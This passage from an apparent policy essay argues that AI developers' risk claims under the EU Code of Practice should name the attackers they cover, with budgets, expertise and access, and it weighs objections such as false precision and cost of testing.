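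The Code is specific about attackers who might steal a model but vague about those who might misuse it.

| Subject | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | State which attackers the defences are meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups. An outside group is roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major hacking infrastructure |
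| Safeguards against misuse | Make them robust enough against jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how the company releases the model. No attacker specified |
| Danger levels | Define them by what the model can do, in measurable terms. No attacker required |
| Estimate of risk | Give the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or words |
| Report to the EU's AI Office | Explain why the risk is acceptable, what the safety margin is, and under which foreseeable conditions the explanation would stop holding |

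The outside group almost exactly matches RAND's OC3. The Code therefore already contains an indexed standard that specifies the attackers' people, time, money and access, and a company can test its defences against it. The Code has no comparable standard for the novice with a chatbot or the expert team with an open model.

The passage on elicitation comes closest. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires developers to match their elicitation to "the capabilities of potential misuse actors" and to the expected use of the model, for instance by adjusting test-time compute, tools, fine-tuning and prompts. An introductory principle of the Code also has developers consider the computing power available when people run the model.

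This makes the attacker part of the test but lets the developer choose the attacker, so two companies that expected attackers with different budgets could report very different abilities for the same model. The AI Office could see the difference, because developers must tell it how they elicited the model and what they assumed about its use, but someone reading only a public summary might miss it.

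The Code also lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the sources of risk. Together with the estimate of probability and severity, these are all the terms of the risk sum. But the Code accepts an estimate in words, such as "moderate", so a developer can comply without writing down any of the terms.

Industry guidance has a different gap, because most companies' policies set no threshold for help to skilled, well-funded groups. In its February 2026 report on cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum found that thresholds had converged on two other dangers: substantial help to people with little expertise, and attacks that a model carries out entirely on its own. The Forum acknowledges that skilled, well-funded groups may be able to do the most damage, but suggests that they may gain less from the models at first and may pay more attention to international norms. The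 espionage campaigns that Anthropic describes cast doubt on the point about norms.

The Forum also leaves open whether to worry more about a small gain for many novices or a gain that enables one very large attack. The risk sum puts the two on the same scale. A thousand novices who each gain 0.1 percentage points and one group that gains 100 both add one expected success, so the comparison depends on how much damage each success would do. But average harm may not be all that matters. A government might reasonably pay more to prevent one collapse of the power grid than many small thefts with the same total cost.

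The Forum and Jackson and colleagues disagree about whether to set limits in terms of risk. The Forum says that risk thresholds measure the right thing but are hard to apply reliably, and notes that most companies use capability thresholds instead. Jackson and colleagues want quantitative thresholds despite the uncertainty, and object that companies' current thresholds are rarely based on specific accounts of who would attack and how. Developers could combine these approaches by keeping a capability threshold as the trigger for action and publishing the estimate of attackers and harm that led them to choose it.

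### Objections to naming the attacker

A company eager to release a model could index its claims to an attacker whom the model barely helps. Naming the attacker at least lets critics see this choice, and the risk sum has a visible gap for every class of attacker the company ignored. It would be better for someone else to choose the attackers. The EU has already written a standard thief into its Code, and could add two or three standard misusers, such as a novice with $30,000 and six months. Regulators would have to revise the list as evidence arrives, since a list of only novices would have missed the five scientists. Companies would still learn to perform well against the listed attackers, as carmakers do with standard crash tests.

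False precision is a more serious worry. A figure of 1.05 per cent a year looks like a measurement, although the true value might plausibly be a seventh of that or twelve times as much. Replacing the number with words does not remove this uncertainty. The Frontier Model Forum admits that developers have to use their own judgement about what counts as "significant" uplift, so two companies can use the word for quite different amounts. Critics can also find the weak assumption behind a number, such as the doubling in Righetti's estimate. Still, readers trust numbers more than they should, so a company should give the range before the central figure. Precision hardly matters if the release would be acceptable at both ends of the range. If it would be acceptable at only one end, the company should not claim that the estimate settles the question.

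Detailed claims could also help attackers. An announcement that safeguards hold against someone with $1,000 but not against someone with $50,000 shows attackers roughly how much they would need to spend. But the budget is much less useful to an attacker than the method, and a company can publish the budget while withholding the method. Anthropic's report on the five scientists withholds their names, institutions and techniques but still lets readers see what kind of people they were. Under the Code, the AI Office receives test results and samples of a model's answers that a company would not want to publish. The drawback is that the public has to trust officials to interpret them well.

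Testing more kinds of attackers takes more money and time. Covering four classes of attackers and three modes of access, with a comparison group for each class, would take 16 groups. At the size of Active Site's groups, that is about 1,200 people, eight times as many as in the original trial. Few developers could do this for every release, and models change faster than eight-week trials can follow. Developers can save effort by testing the absolute success of the strongest attackers first, since a low upper limit on their success also applies to weaker attackers. They can also skip a class if even high estimates of its attempts and uplift would add little to the sum. The Code lets developers do less for a model that is similar to or safer than one already assessed, and allows simpler compliance for small companies. The burden would still be heavy for a small developer of open models, but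 its alternative is to narrow its claim rather than make a broader one with less evidence.

The public may hear only "safe" or "dangerous" anyway. When Anthropic described the five cases, it said it was not asserting harmful intent. Volz's New York Times report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, referred to "potential plots", though it also explained that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. A headline would probably drop the qualifications from a long indexed claim too. But a company can write the short version itself and start with what it has not ruled out: "We have not ruled out that this model helps expert teams. We have ruled it out for untrained individuals using our website." Readers who remember only the first sentence will worry too much about some attackers, but that is a less dangerous mistake than believing the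 company has ruled out help to all of them.
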